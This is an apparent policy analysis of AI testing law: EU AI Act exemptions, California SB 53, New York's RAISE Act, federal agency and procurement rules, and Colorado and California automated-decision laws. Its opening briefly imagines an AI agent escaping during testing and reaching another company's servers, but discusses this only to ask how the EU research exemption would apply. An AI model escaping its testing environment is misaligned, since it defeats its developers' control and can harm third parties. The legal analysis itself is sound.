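Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. An agent that escapes by accident and reaches another company's servers is in the real world, but its escape doesn't fit that definition well. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* finds the boundary between laboratory and real-world use blurred even in medicine, where the intended purpose is usually much clearer.

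The answer probably depends on the status of the model:

- If the developer never markets the model or puts it into service, the exemption is hard to get around.
- If the developer later markets the model, it must by then have assessed the risks from its development. An assessment that ignored an escape during testing would be difficult to defend, even if the escape itself was exempt.
- If the model was already on the market when the test took place, Article 2(8) doesn't seem to help, because it covers only activity before that point.

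Internal use makes the second and third cases more common than they might appear. The European Commission's official Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), says that a model also counts as marketed if its provider puts it into service as part of the provider's own system. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A developer whose European staff use an unreleased model for their daily work may therefore already have full duties for it. If only staff in California use it, the developer can argue that nobody has put it into service in the EU.

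Despite the exemption, a provider must still evaluate a model before release, because it has to fulfil that duty by the time it markets the model. The dispute is about whether the Commission can police how safely the provider conducts those evaluations. The Commission's position looks reasonable for models that reached the market but weak for those that didn't.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning. The main duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sold it in the EU would have to evaluate it under EU law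 but would have no duties under SB 53.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, how it decides whether to deploy a model and how it uses outside evaluators. Before or at the time of releasing a new model, it must publish a report that summarises:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
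- the other steps it took under its framework.

Smaller developers above the computing threshold publish only basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions.

California's SB 53 makes testing compulsory only indirectly. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk, and they must follow it. The law doesn't prescribe a test, a method or a passing score, so each developer decides how demanding its assessment is. A company that promises in its framework to run 200 hacking tasks on every new model must run them. If it later decides that 50 are enough, it can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

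The law treats a single incident as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in specified ways such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. It does not cover discrimination. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that could face a fine of €600 million in the EU. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may matter more, because it makes a careless safety report legally risky.

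The law also covers models that a company hasn't released. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The requirement applies to "any" assessment, so a company that hasn't done one has nothing to summarise. Still, California addresses internal use explicitly, whereas EU officials have to infer their authority over it from several provisions.

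New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold.

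Because the rules overlap, a developer that meets the EU Code's standard should have most of the material the two states require, though it would have to publish more of it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, draws mainly on the Code and also on SB 53.

Congress could override both state laws by passing a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year pause on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Neither the vote nor the order displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

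### Federal testing by agreement

The US federal government tests some models before release, but only when the developer agrees. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give the Commerce Department access to major new models before and after release, through what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A developer without such an agreement can release a model that the federal government has not tested.

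Government testers can bring expertise that companies lack, especially when a realistic test requires classified information about weapons. But the public learns little about the results, so outsiders can't tell whether an agreement of this kind produced a good evaluation. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that a new federal process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, while many of its details remained confidential.

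The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is broader and also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight. By 31 December, each company is supposed to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the date.

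The deadline applies only to hiring the auditor. The companies' dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors may therefore start before anyone has decided what standards to audit against. They could still usefully check whether a company follows its own framework, which California's law makes enforceable.

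Whether the accord will become law is uncertain. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the White House as considering binding rules. However, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on the day of the signing, the vice president stressed the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

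### A duty to evaluate and a duty to publish

| Rule | Must the developer evaluate the model? | Who receives the results? | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 53 | No set evaluation, but it must document what it did | The AI Office, on request | Applies |
| EU, Article 55 | Yes, including adversarial testing | The AI Office; signatories publish summaries as necessary | Applies |
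| California, SB 53 | Only as its own framework provides | The public, in summary | Applies |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | The public, in summary | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Federal testing agreements | Only if it has agreed to take part | The government and the developer | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | No legal duty | The company and its auditor | Voluntary; auditor due by 31 December |

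A developer that decides not to test whether its new model can help someone make a biological weapon is almost certainly in breach of Article 55, even if it admits the omission. If the law only required developers to publish information, the developer could comply by stating that it ran no such test. SB 53 falls between the two. The developer is in breach if its framework promised the test, and possibly also if the framework has no credible way of assessing catastrophic risk.

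If the developer runs the test badly, EU officials are well placed to notice because they can demand the samples and repeat the test, but there are too few of them to read everything. In California, thousands of researchers, journalists and competitors can read the summary, but it may not include enough detail for them to spot the mistake.

Under a duty to publish, the state doesn't need to know which tests are best, which is an advantage when a good test can become obsolete within months. Competitors can also see what the most careful company does, and customers can ask the others why they do less. But the duty can discourage testing, because a developer that tests thoroughly has more bad results to disclose than one that barely tests. Liability creates the same problem for employers who measure their own hiring gaps. Article 55 removes much of the incentive to avoid testing, because failing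 to test is itself a breach.

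## US federal rules on testing AI

No general federal statute requires private companies to evaluate AI before they deploy it. Existing federal requirements apply to government agencies, companies that sell to them, and companies in a few closely regulated industries.

### The voluntary NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Companies are free to ignore it. The framework has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage, and most of the testing comes under "measure". An organisation that follows this part will:

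- choose metrics for its most significant risks, and record any risks it can't measure;
- test the system in conditions similar to those in which people will use it;
- evaluate safety, security, privacy, fairness and several other properties, and document the results;
- involve assessors who did not develop the system;
- keep tracking the risks after deployment.

The framework is unusually explicit about fairness for a US federal text, but it doesn't set a standard that a system must reach. Friedler and Selbst quote its statement that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and point out that an organisation with a high tolerance could follow it while doing little or nothing about its risks. Suppose two lenders each find that their software wrongly rejects 6% of creditworthy men and 11% of creditworthy women. One fixes the software, while the other records the gap and accepts it. Both have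 followed the framework, though the lender that accepted the gap may have broken lending law.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A company could still compare error rates between groups, but it might get less help from NIST.

### What agencies must do before using high-impact AI

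*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets out the strongest federal duties to test AI. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it as memorandum M-25-21. It applies to nearly all executive agencies, including independent regulators, and covers AI that they already use. It doesn't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow its testing rules. According to a footnote, it governs "only agencies' own use of AI" and creates no rights for the public, so if an untested program wrongly rejects someone's benefits claim, that person can't rely on the memorandum in court.

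The testing duties apply only to high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for something an agency decides or does, and if the consequences are material or significant, or have legal or binding force. Those consequences may concern civil rights, privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, strategic assets, or access to things such as housing, credit, jobs and government services. Agencies must presume that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including facial recognition by police, medical diagnosis, decisions about federal benefits and screening applicants for federal jobs.

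Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks. Both the tests and the plans must reflect "expected real-world outcomes". The memorandum doesn't set a metric, sample size or pass mark and, unlike Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, doesn't require anyone to set thresholds in advance.

Agencies often buy AI systems without getting access to the code, model or data. They must then test the systems another way, such as by sending queries and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results. The second method is riskier because the vendor runs the test and could later train its system on that data. The memorandum's procurement advice encourages agencies to check that vendors haven't done this, but doesn't require it.

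Suppose a benefits agency wants to use a program that flags suspicious claims. It tests the program on 4,000 past claims that investigators found to be honest, and the program wrongly flags 120 (3%). The agency plans for staff to review every flag before they stop a payment. That would probably satisfy the testing requirement. But 400 of the claims came from members of an ethnic minority, and the program flagged 30 of these (7.5%), compared with 90 of the other 3,600 (2.5%). The testing requirement doesn't oblige the agency to compare error rates by ethnicity.

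The agency might still discover the gap through its impact assessment, which it must also complete before deployment. The assessment must document:

- the purpose and expected benefit of the AI, compared with the agency's existing process;
- the quality of the data and their suitability for the purpose, including any information about legally protected groups;
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination;
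- a schedule for reassessing the system;
- costs and expected savings;
- the findings of an independent reviewer;
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

The agency can hardly judge the effect on civil rights without comparing groups, but a paragraph of general discussion would probably be accepted. Much depends on the reviewer, who works for the agency but must not have helped develop the system. The reviewer can't block deployment, but the person who accepts the risk must see any comments first. This is still a stronger check than internal control under the EU Act, where the people who wrote the file may also approve it.

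Agencies must reassess a system after a "significant modification", meaning a change to the system or its context that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. This definition seems more practical than the EU's "substantial modification" because a hospital that retrained its triage tool would have to check whether the old miss rates still applied, rather than whether the vendor had foreseen the change.

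The other five minimum practices are to monitor the system in use, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a human review or appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had adopted the practices, and they must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that doesn't comply. OMB can ask for the evidence, but the memorandum doesn't provide for fines or outside inspectors.

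An agency can lawfully use high-impact AI without following every practice if it has a waiver or is running an exempt pilot programme. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilot programmes are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. The memorandum doesn't define "limited", so it is unclear whether a year-long trial on 20,000 benefits claims would count.

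### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which the Biden administration had issued in March 2024. Friedler and Selbst trace M-24-10 to a decade of research and advocacy on the harms of automated decisions. Much of that work informed the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding White House paper of 2022. OMB then turned many of the paper's recommendations into duties for agencies and reused some of its sentences about testing systems in their real-world context. Friedler helped write the *Blueprint* and contributed to M-24-10, which may explain why the article emphasises both documents' influence.

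The two memoranda are similar despite the change of president. Both require testing before deployment and an impact assessment with independent review, and both require agencies to stop using systems that don't comply. This is partly because Congress had passed two statutes ordering OMB to write such guidance, and Biden had never revoked a 2020 Trump executive order that set principles for federal AI. Friedler and Selbst also argue that any large bureaucracy needs a document of this kind, because general principles don't specify what an agency should do and OMB can't write separate rules for more than 2,000 uses of AI.

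The 2024 memorandum had separate categories for AI that affected safety and AI that affected rights, with extra duties for the latter. The 2025 version merged the categories and dropped two of those duties, which were to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and to let people opt out of such decisions. It also removed election infrastructure and many uses in education, such as detecting cheating, from the list of uses presumed to fall within the merged category.

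The most important change for testing concerns discrimination. Under the 2024 memorandum, agencies had to assess whether AI that affected rights performed significantly differently across demographic groups. They also had to mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", and stop using the AI for decisions if they couldn't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. The benefits agency would therefore have had to compare the 7.5% with the 2.5%. The 2025 memorandum doesn't contain the words "bias" or "equity". It requires "appropriate mitigations" and monitoring for harms, including possible violations of civil rights law.

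Friedler and Selbst think OMB probably meant to weaken the protections against discrimination, and the evidence supports them. The duty to compare groups didn't repeat anything else in the memorandum, so deleting it removed a test. OMB may also have only wanted a shorter document. The new version has about 9,700 words instead of 14,700, and Friedler and Selbst accept that some of the deleted text was repetitive.

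The meaning of "unlawful" has also become narrower in practice. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump rejected disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be illegal because it affects one group much more than another. An executive order can't repeal the statutes behind that doctrine, but an agency that followed the order might find that its program flagged honest minority claimants three times as often as other honest claimants and still conclude that it had nothing unlawful to mitigate.

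### When is a hiring tool high-impact?

Agencies don't have to follow any of the minimum practices for a tool they classify as not high-impact. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that several uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. OPM's *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, a blog post about the advice, puts the average time to hire at 87 days and says "overly cautious" readings of the high-impact standard have slowed the adoption of AI.

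In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Kupor (2026) accepts that agencies must presume that AI for screening applicants is high-impact. But the presumption no longer applies if the AI's output isn't a principal basis for the decision. In OPM's view, the output usually isn't a principal basis if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result, because the official's own judgement then justifies the decision. If the official merely approves what the AI produced, the output is still a principal basis.

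| Use of AI in hiring | Usually not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job announcements | An official reviews, revises and adopts the draft | An official adopts it without a substantive, documented review |
| Screening CVs against minimum qualifications | An official reviews the full application and bases the decision on it | Officials approve the AI's output without reviewing the application |
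| Scoring or ranking candidates | An official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the candidate's answers | Nobody can trace or review how the AI produced the score |
| Checking files before a job offer | The AI only points out possible problems, which staff verify | The output influences a candidate's ranking, rating or eligibility |
| Analysing completed hiring | No decision about an individual depends on the analysis | The agency must assess the use again if it applies the results to an individual |

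The main text of Kupor's memorandum lists four generally exempt uses. Scoring and ranking appear only in an appendix, which applies much the same reasoning to them. An agency that read only the main text could easily miss that OPM thinks even a ranking tool can be exempt from the minimum practices.

FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clear instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job without counting as high-impact. For example, an AI summary that leaves out a candidate's best qualification could change the outcome even though a person makes the decision.

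OPM can cite a footnote in M-25-21 that allows AI to be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the decision. Critics can reply that the memorandum's definition of high-impact AI says "a" principal basis, not "the" principal basis, so an AI summary could be one of several. The memorandum also states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

A practical objection seems stronger to me than either textual argument.

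Reading 600 job applications properly, at 10 minutes each, would take an official 100 hours. Reading only AI summaries, at two minutes each, would take 20. Reviewing every full application meets OPM's conditions but saves little time. If the official saves the 80 hours, they are probably relying on the summaries, which makes the tool high-impact. OPM tries to address this by telling agencies to check the AI's accuracy on samples, especially where it would remove someone from consideration. That is sensible, but it means testing the tool without applying the other minimum practices.

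OPM's advice isn't binding. Kupor describes it as OPM's view, developed in consultation with OMB, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. If an agency decides that a use presumed to be high-impact isn't, it must record the decision in writing and publish a summary.

Before deploying every hiring tool, and periodically afterwards, agencies must also verify that any AI-assisted ranking correctly applies the legal preference for veterans and that disabled applicants can use the system. These checks do not require agencies to compare results between ethnic groups. In the EU, by contrast, a tool that evaluates individual applicants will be high-risk no matter how carefully a person reviews its output, because the Act's exemption never covers profiling.

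### Testing through government contracts

OMB can't use M-25-21 to bind private companies, but agencies can put similar duties into contracts. A companion memorandum on procurement, which Friedler and Selbst quote, requires contracts for high-impact AI to ensure compliance with the minimum practices. A vendor that wants to sell the fraud-flagging program may therefore have to help the agency test it.

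Separate contract rules address political bias. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. OMB's implementing memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, requires agencies to obtain documents from vendors such as a model card, which summarises a model's training, limitations and evaluation results. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Pentagon gave its acquisition leaders guidance on the same principles in October 2026.

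"Bias" in these rules mostly means political slant rather than unequal treatment of groups. A vendor could therefore have good evidence that its system is ideologically neutral without any evidence about whether it discriminates.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, has written a broader contract clause. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert published that month by the law firm Wiley. It covers purchases of chatbots, AI agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, so it already applies, but formal rulemaking must still follow.

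*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the policy's terms on evaluation. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective and have it acknowledge uncertainty. The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time. Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases biased output, weakens safety guardrails or makes the model perform worse.

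None of these provisions clearly requires a test before deployment. The government has the right to assess the model but isn't required to. The seven-day rule gives contractors a reason to test each update, since they can't report a decline they haven't noticed, but a contractor that doesn't test may have nothing to report.

The clause gives agencies access to some of the vendor's evidence. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) notes that contractors must provide, on request, documentation and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles, although GSA deleted the list of principles from the final text. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but objected to the undefined phrase "ideological content", which officials could use to reject a model whose answers they dislike. Vendors can't design a good test for ideological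 content unless the contract defines it.

### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to the EU's model of proof before sale. Companies must get its permission before they sell most AI medical devices. For the highest-risk devices, the company has to provide scientific evidence that they are safe and effective. For most AI devices, the company only has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The evidence usually includes tests of the software's accuracy, but the FDA doesn't always require a clinical trial.

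Medical device law doesn't require a separate fairness test. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that companies report how well AI devices work for different groups, including groups defined by sex, age and ethnicity. The recommendation isn't binding, but FDA reviewers can ask for these figures if they are missing and refuse clearance if the evidence is inadequate. This gives them far more influence than officials who can only request documentation once a product is on sale.

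Some medical software doesn't need this review. Under a 2016 statute, certain programs that advise doctors aren't devices if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. In January 2026 guidance, the FDA interpreted this exclusion more broadly. The reasoning resembles OPM's approach to hiring and has the same weakness, because a busy doctor who could check the advice may not do so.

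### Banks

Bank regulators expect banks to validate the models they rely on, including AI models for lending. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) set out the approach in 2011 guidance. Banks were to examine a model's design and data, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. The people doing this work were to document it and be independent of those who built or used the model.

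Regulators have since relaxed their expectations. In October 2025, for instance, the OCC told banks with up to $30 billion in assets that they didn't need to validate every model every year. Departing from guidance doesn't by itself break the law, but examiners can act if poor models make a bank unsafe.

Validation checks whether a model works and needn't include a fairness test. A model could predict defaults accurately and still reject far more women than men. Lenders look for such gaps mainly because of fair-lending laws. That incentive may be weakening, because in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

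### Health-care decision tools

The federal health department addressed discrimination more directly in a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. The rule covers hospitals, insurers and other health-care organisations that receive federal funds. It prohibits them from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care, whether or not the tools use AI. From May 2025, it also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

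A hospital can comply by reading a vendor's documentation and changing how staff use the tool, so the rule doesn't necessarily require a test. Checking a tool's inputs can also miss serious problems. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used program that selected patients for extra care. It didn't use race as an input, but it predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers found this by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score, a test that the duty to identify inputs wouldn't have required.

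## US state and city rules on automated decisions

Some states and cities regulate the private employers, lenders and landlords that federal rules mostly don't cover. Colorado passed the most ambitious of these laws in 2024 but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect, and the replacement doesn't require any tests. California gives companies legal reasons to test their hiring tools but doesn't directly require it. New York City requires a yearly audit.

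### Colorado's 2024 act

SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, was the first comprehensive state law on AI, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). It covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how AI treats or affects groups defined by race, sex, age, disability and similar characteristics.

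A deployer would also have had to:

- run a risk management programme;
- write an impact assessment for each system, at least once a year and after any substantial modification;
- check each year that the system wasn't causing algorithmic discrimination;
- tell the state attorney general if it found that a system had discriminated.

Developers would have had to explain to customers how they had evaluated a system for performance and discrimination before selling it. The act didn't prescribe a metric or a pass mark, but a company would almost certainly have needed to compare results between groups to complete the yearly check. These requirements made the act the closest American equivalent to the EU's high-risk duties, though it put more of the work on deployers. A company that followed the required steps would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could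 have rebutted that presumption with evidence.

### The arguments over repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations, objecting to a "complex compliance regime" (quoted in a law firm's analysis, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). In August 2025, lawmakers postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. That same month, Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, called it "really problematic" (quoted in xAI's 2026 court complaint against the state). In March 2026, a work group of industry experts, business representatives and consumer advocates proposed a new framework.

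xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued on 9 April. PPC Land (2026) lists four constitutional grounds: free speech, due process, equal protection and the limits on a state's power to burden trade with other states. The free-speech argument was that the act made developers "embed the state's preferred views" in their systems, in words that Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes from the complaint. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later with its own equal protection claim.

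The free-speech argument is easier to make about a chatbot's answers than about a score that decides who gets an interview. An employer can compare the rejection rates of men and women without expressing any view. The argument becomes somewhat stronger if the law then requires the employer to retrain the model to close a gap, because the law is affecting what the model produces. No court has decided the question.

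The complaint about complexity was stronger. An employer can't tell from the "reasonable care" standard whether a gap of three percentage points is acceptable, or one of ten. Companies could use the presumption to reduce their legal risk, but only if they completed the paperwork that the governor considered excessive.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy and civil rights, makes the main case against repeal. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objects that the new law drops the duty of care, risk programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. It adds that many of the industries likely to use these systems are exempt, and that people can't sue over breaches of the new law.

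As EPIC says, Colorado gave up its testing requirements when it replaced its 2024 act. Both houses passed the replacement by large majorities, and the governor signed it on 14 May 2026. Nobody lost an existing protection, because the 2024 act never applied. Lawmakers could still have cut the paperwork and kept the yearly check for discrimination.

### What the replacement requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. It regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the technology's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

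Deployers must tell people that they use the technology, and can do so with a prominent public notice. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must describe the decision and the technology's role in it within 30 days. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the available primary evidence, must not simply defer to the system, and must have the authority to overturn the decision.

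Developers must give deployers a description of the system's intended uses, the categories of its training data and its known limitations, along with instructions for monitoring and human review. Both must keep records for at least three years to show that they complied.

None of these duties requires anyone to test a system. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) lists risk programmes and impact assessments among deployers' new duties, but neither appears in the signed text.

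Developers have to disclose only "known" limitations, so a developer that never compared how often its program rejects qualified men and qualified women has no known difference to disclose.

The retail chain that built its own program for ranking job applicants would not have to provide even this documentation, because Colorado's act does not count companies that build a tool only for internal use as developers. The chain would be only a deployer in Colorado, but under the EU Act it would be the provider and would have to test the program before using it.

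Human review corrects individual mistakes but may not reveal a pattern. Suppose the chain rejects an applicant on 10 March 2027 and sends the explanation by 9 April. The applicant asks for a review, and a recruiter finds that the program misread a foreign diploma. The recruiter can correct that application without checking whether the program made the same mistake on others.

Under the act, companies still have some reason to test. Discrimination law continues to apply, and courts must divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. The act also voids most contract terms that would shift one company's own liability for discrimination to the other, so a vendor generally can't protect itself by having every customer promise to cover its losses.

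Rules under Colorado's separate privacy act come a little closer to requiring testing. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, companies that use profiling for certain important decisions must state in a privacy notice whether they have evaluated the system for accuracy, fairness or bias. A company that has done no evaluation can comply by saying so. The privacy act also generally doesn't protect people when they apply for jobs.

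### Colorado's unfinished rules and the lawsuit

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules to implement the act before it takes effect. The official page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, lists 11 August 2026 for the first draft and 26 October for the hearing. A revised draft came out on 6 October. The final rules do not appear to have been issued yet, less than a month before the deadline.

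The first draft of the rules went slightly further than the act by including testing, alongside known risks and limitations, among the subjects that developers would have to disclose (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). The attorney general also asked for comments on whether to specify how developers should describe those limitations (Ogletree Deakins, 2026). If the final rules require developers to disclose that they did no testing, buyers could at least find this out and choose another product.

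Businesses have objected more to the draft's test for material influence. The October version presumes that an output influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argues that this presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion independently.

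The arithmetic supports that objection. If a recruiter and a program each judge 90% of applicants correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of applicants (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%) without either influencing the other. But an employer could rebut the presumption with evidence from the time showing that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information. An employer without such evidence would mostly owe notices and a human review, which seems a tolerable burden if the presumption is occasionally wrong. EPIC, by contrast, criticised the draft as too lenient. Its lawyer testified at the October hearing that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

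The lawsuit will probably delay enforcement even if the rules are ready. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued on 27 April, requires xAI to ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block on the law. The attorney general can't take action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same legislative session, including SB 26-189.

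Lawyers have read xAI's filing deadline differently. Davis Wright Tremaine put it at 11 June 2026, four weeks after the governor signed the new law. But the order gives xAI 28 days from the final adoption of rules, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the timing the same way. If the attorney general adopted the rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to file, and the court might take months to rule. The act would then be in force from 1 January without state enforcement.

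The order isn't limited to one company, although Jenner & Block describes the pause as protecting xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that violations during the pause won't be investigated or penalized.

xAI may have little left to challenge, since the new law removed many of the provisions it attacked. Federal opposition has outlasted them, though. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a federal proposal against state AI laws still singled out the repealed act.

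Enforcement may be lenient at first, even after the pause ends. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Until 2030, a company must normally get 60 days to fix a fixable violation before facing enforcement, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

### California's written risk assessment

California regulates automated decisions mainly through its consumer privacy act, which also protects employees and job applicants. Regulations that the state's privacy agency completed in September 2025 require a company to write a risk assessment before it starts certain kinds of processing. These include selling personal information and using automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for a "significant decision" about finance, housing, education, employment or health care.

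The company must describe why it needs the data, how the technology works and the assumptions behind its logic. It must also describe the benefits, the safeguards it plans to use, and the possible harms to people, including unlawful discrimination. The assessment's stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits. A named person with authority over the decision must approve the assessment.

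This duty has applied to new processing since 1 January 2026. A company that was using a hiring program before then has until 31 December 2027 to write its assessment, so it can run the program without one for the first two years of the new rules. Companies must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. The agency will receive summary information from April 2028 and can require a company to submit a full assessment within 30 days.

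The assessment is an analysis of a planned use and doesn't have to include test results. The regulations mention policies to ensure that the technology works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate, but only as an example of a safeguard a company might consider. A company could therefore identify discrimination as a risk, promise to train its staff and start using the program without testing it.

### California's exception for hiring and admissions

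California's rules on decision technology itself start on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) finds California's definition of the technology much narrower than Colorado's. California's rules cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. A company falls outside the rules if a human reviewer understands the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

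California also exempts many smaller companies, while Colorado's act has no size threshold. California's rules cover only businesses that have revenue of roughly $28 million or more, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information.

A company that uses covered technology must normally let people opt out of it or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Hiring and admissions decisions are exempt if the company uses the technology only to assess how well someone would perform in the job or course, and if the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

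The exception could save an employer a lot of work. Without it, if 10,000 people apply and 5% opt out, recruiters would have to assess 500 applications another way, which would take about 83 hours at 10 minutes each. An employer that relies on the exception must still notify applicants and answer their requests for information.

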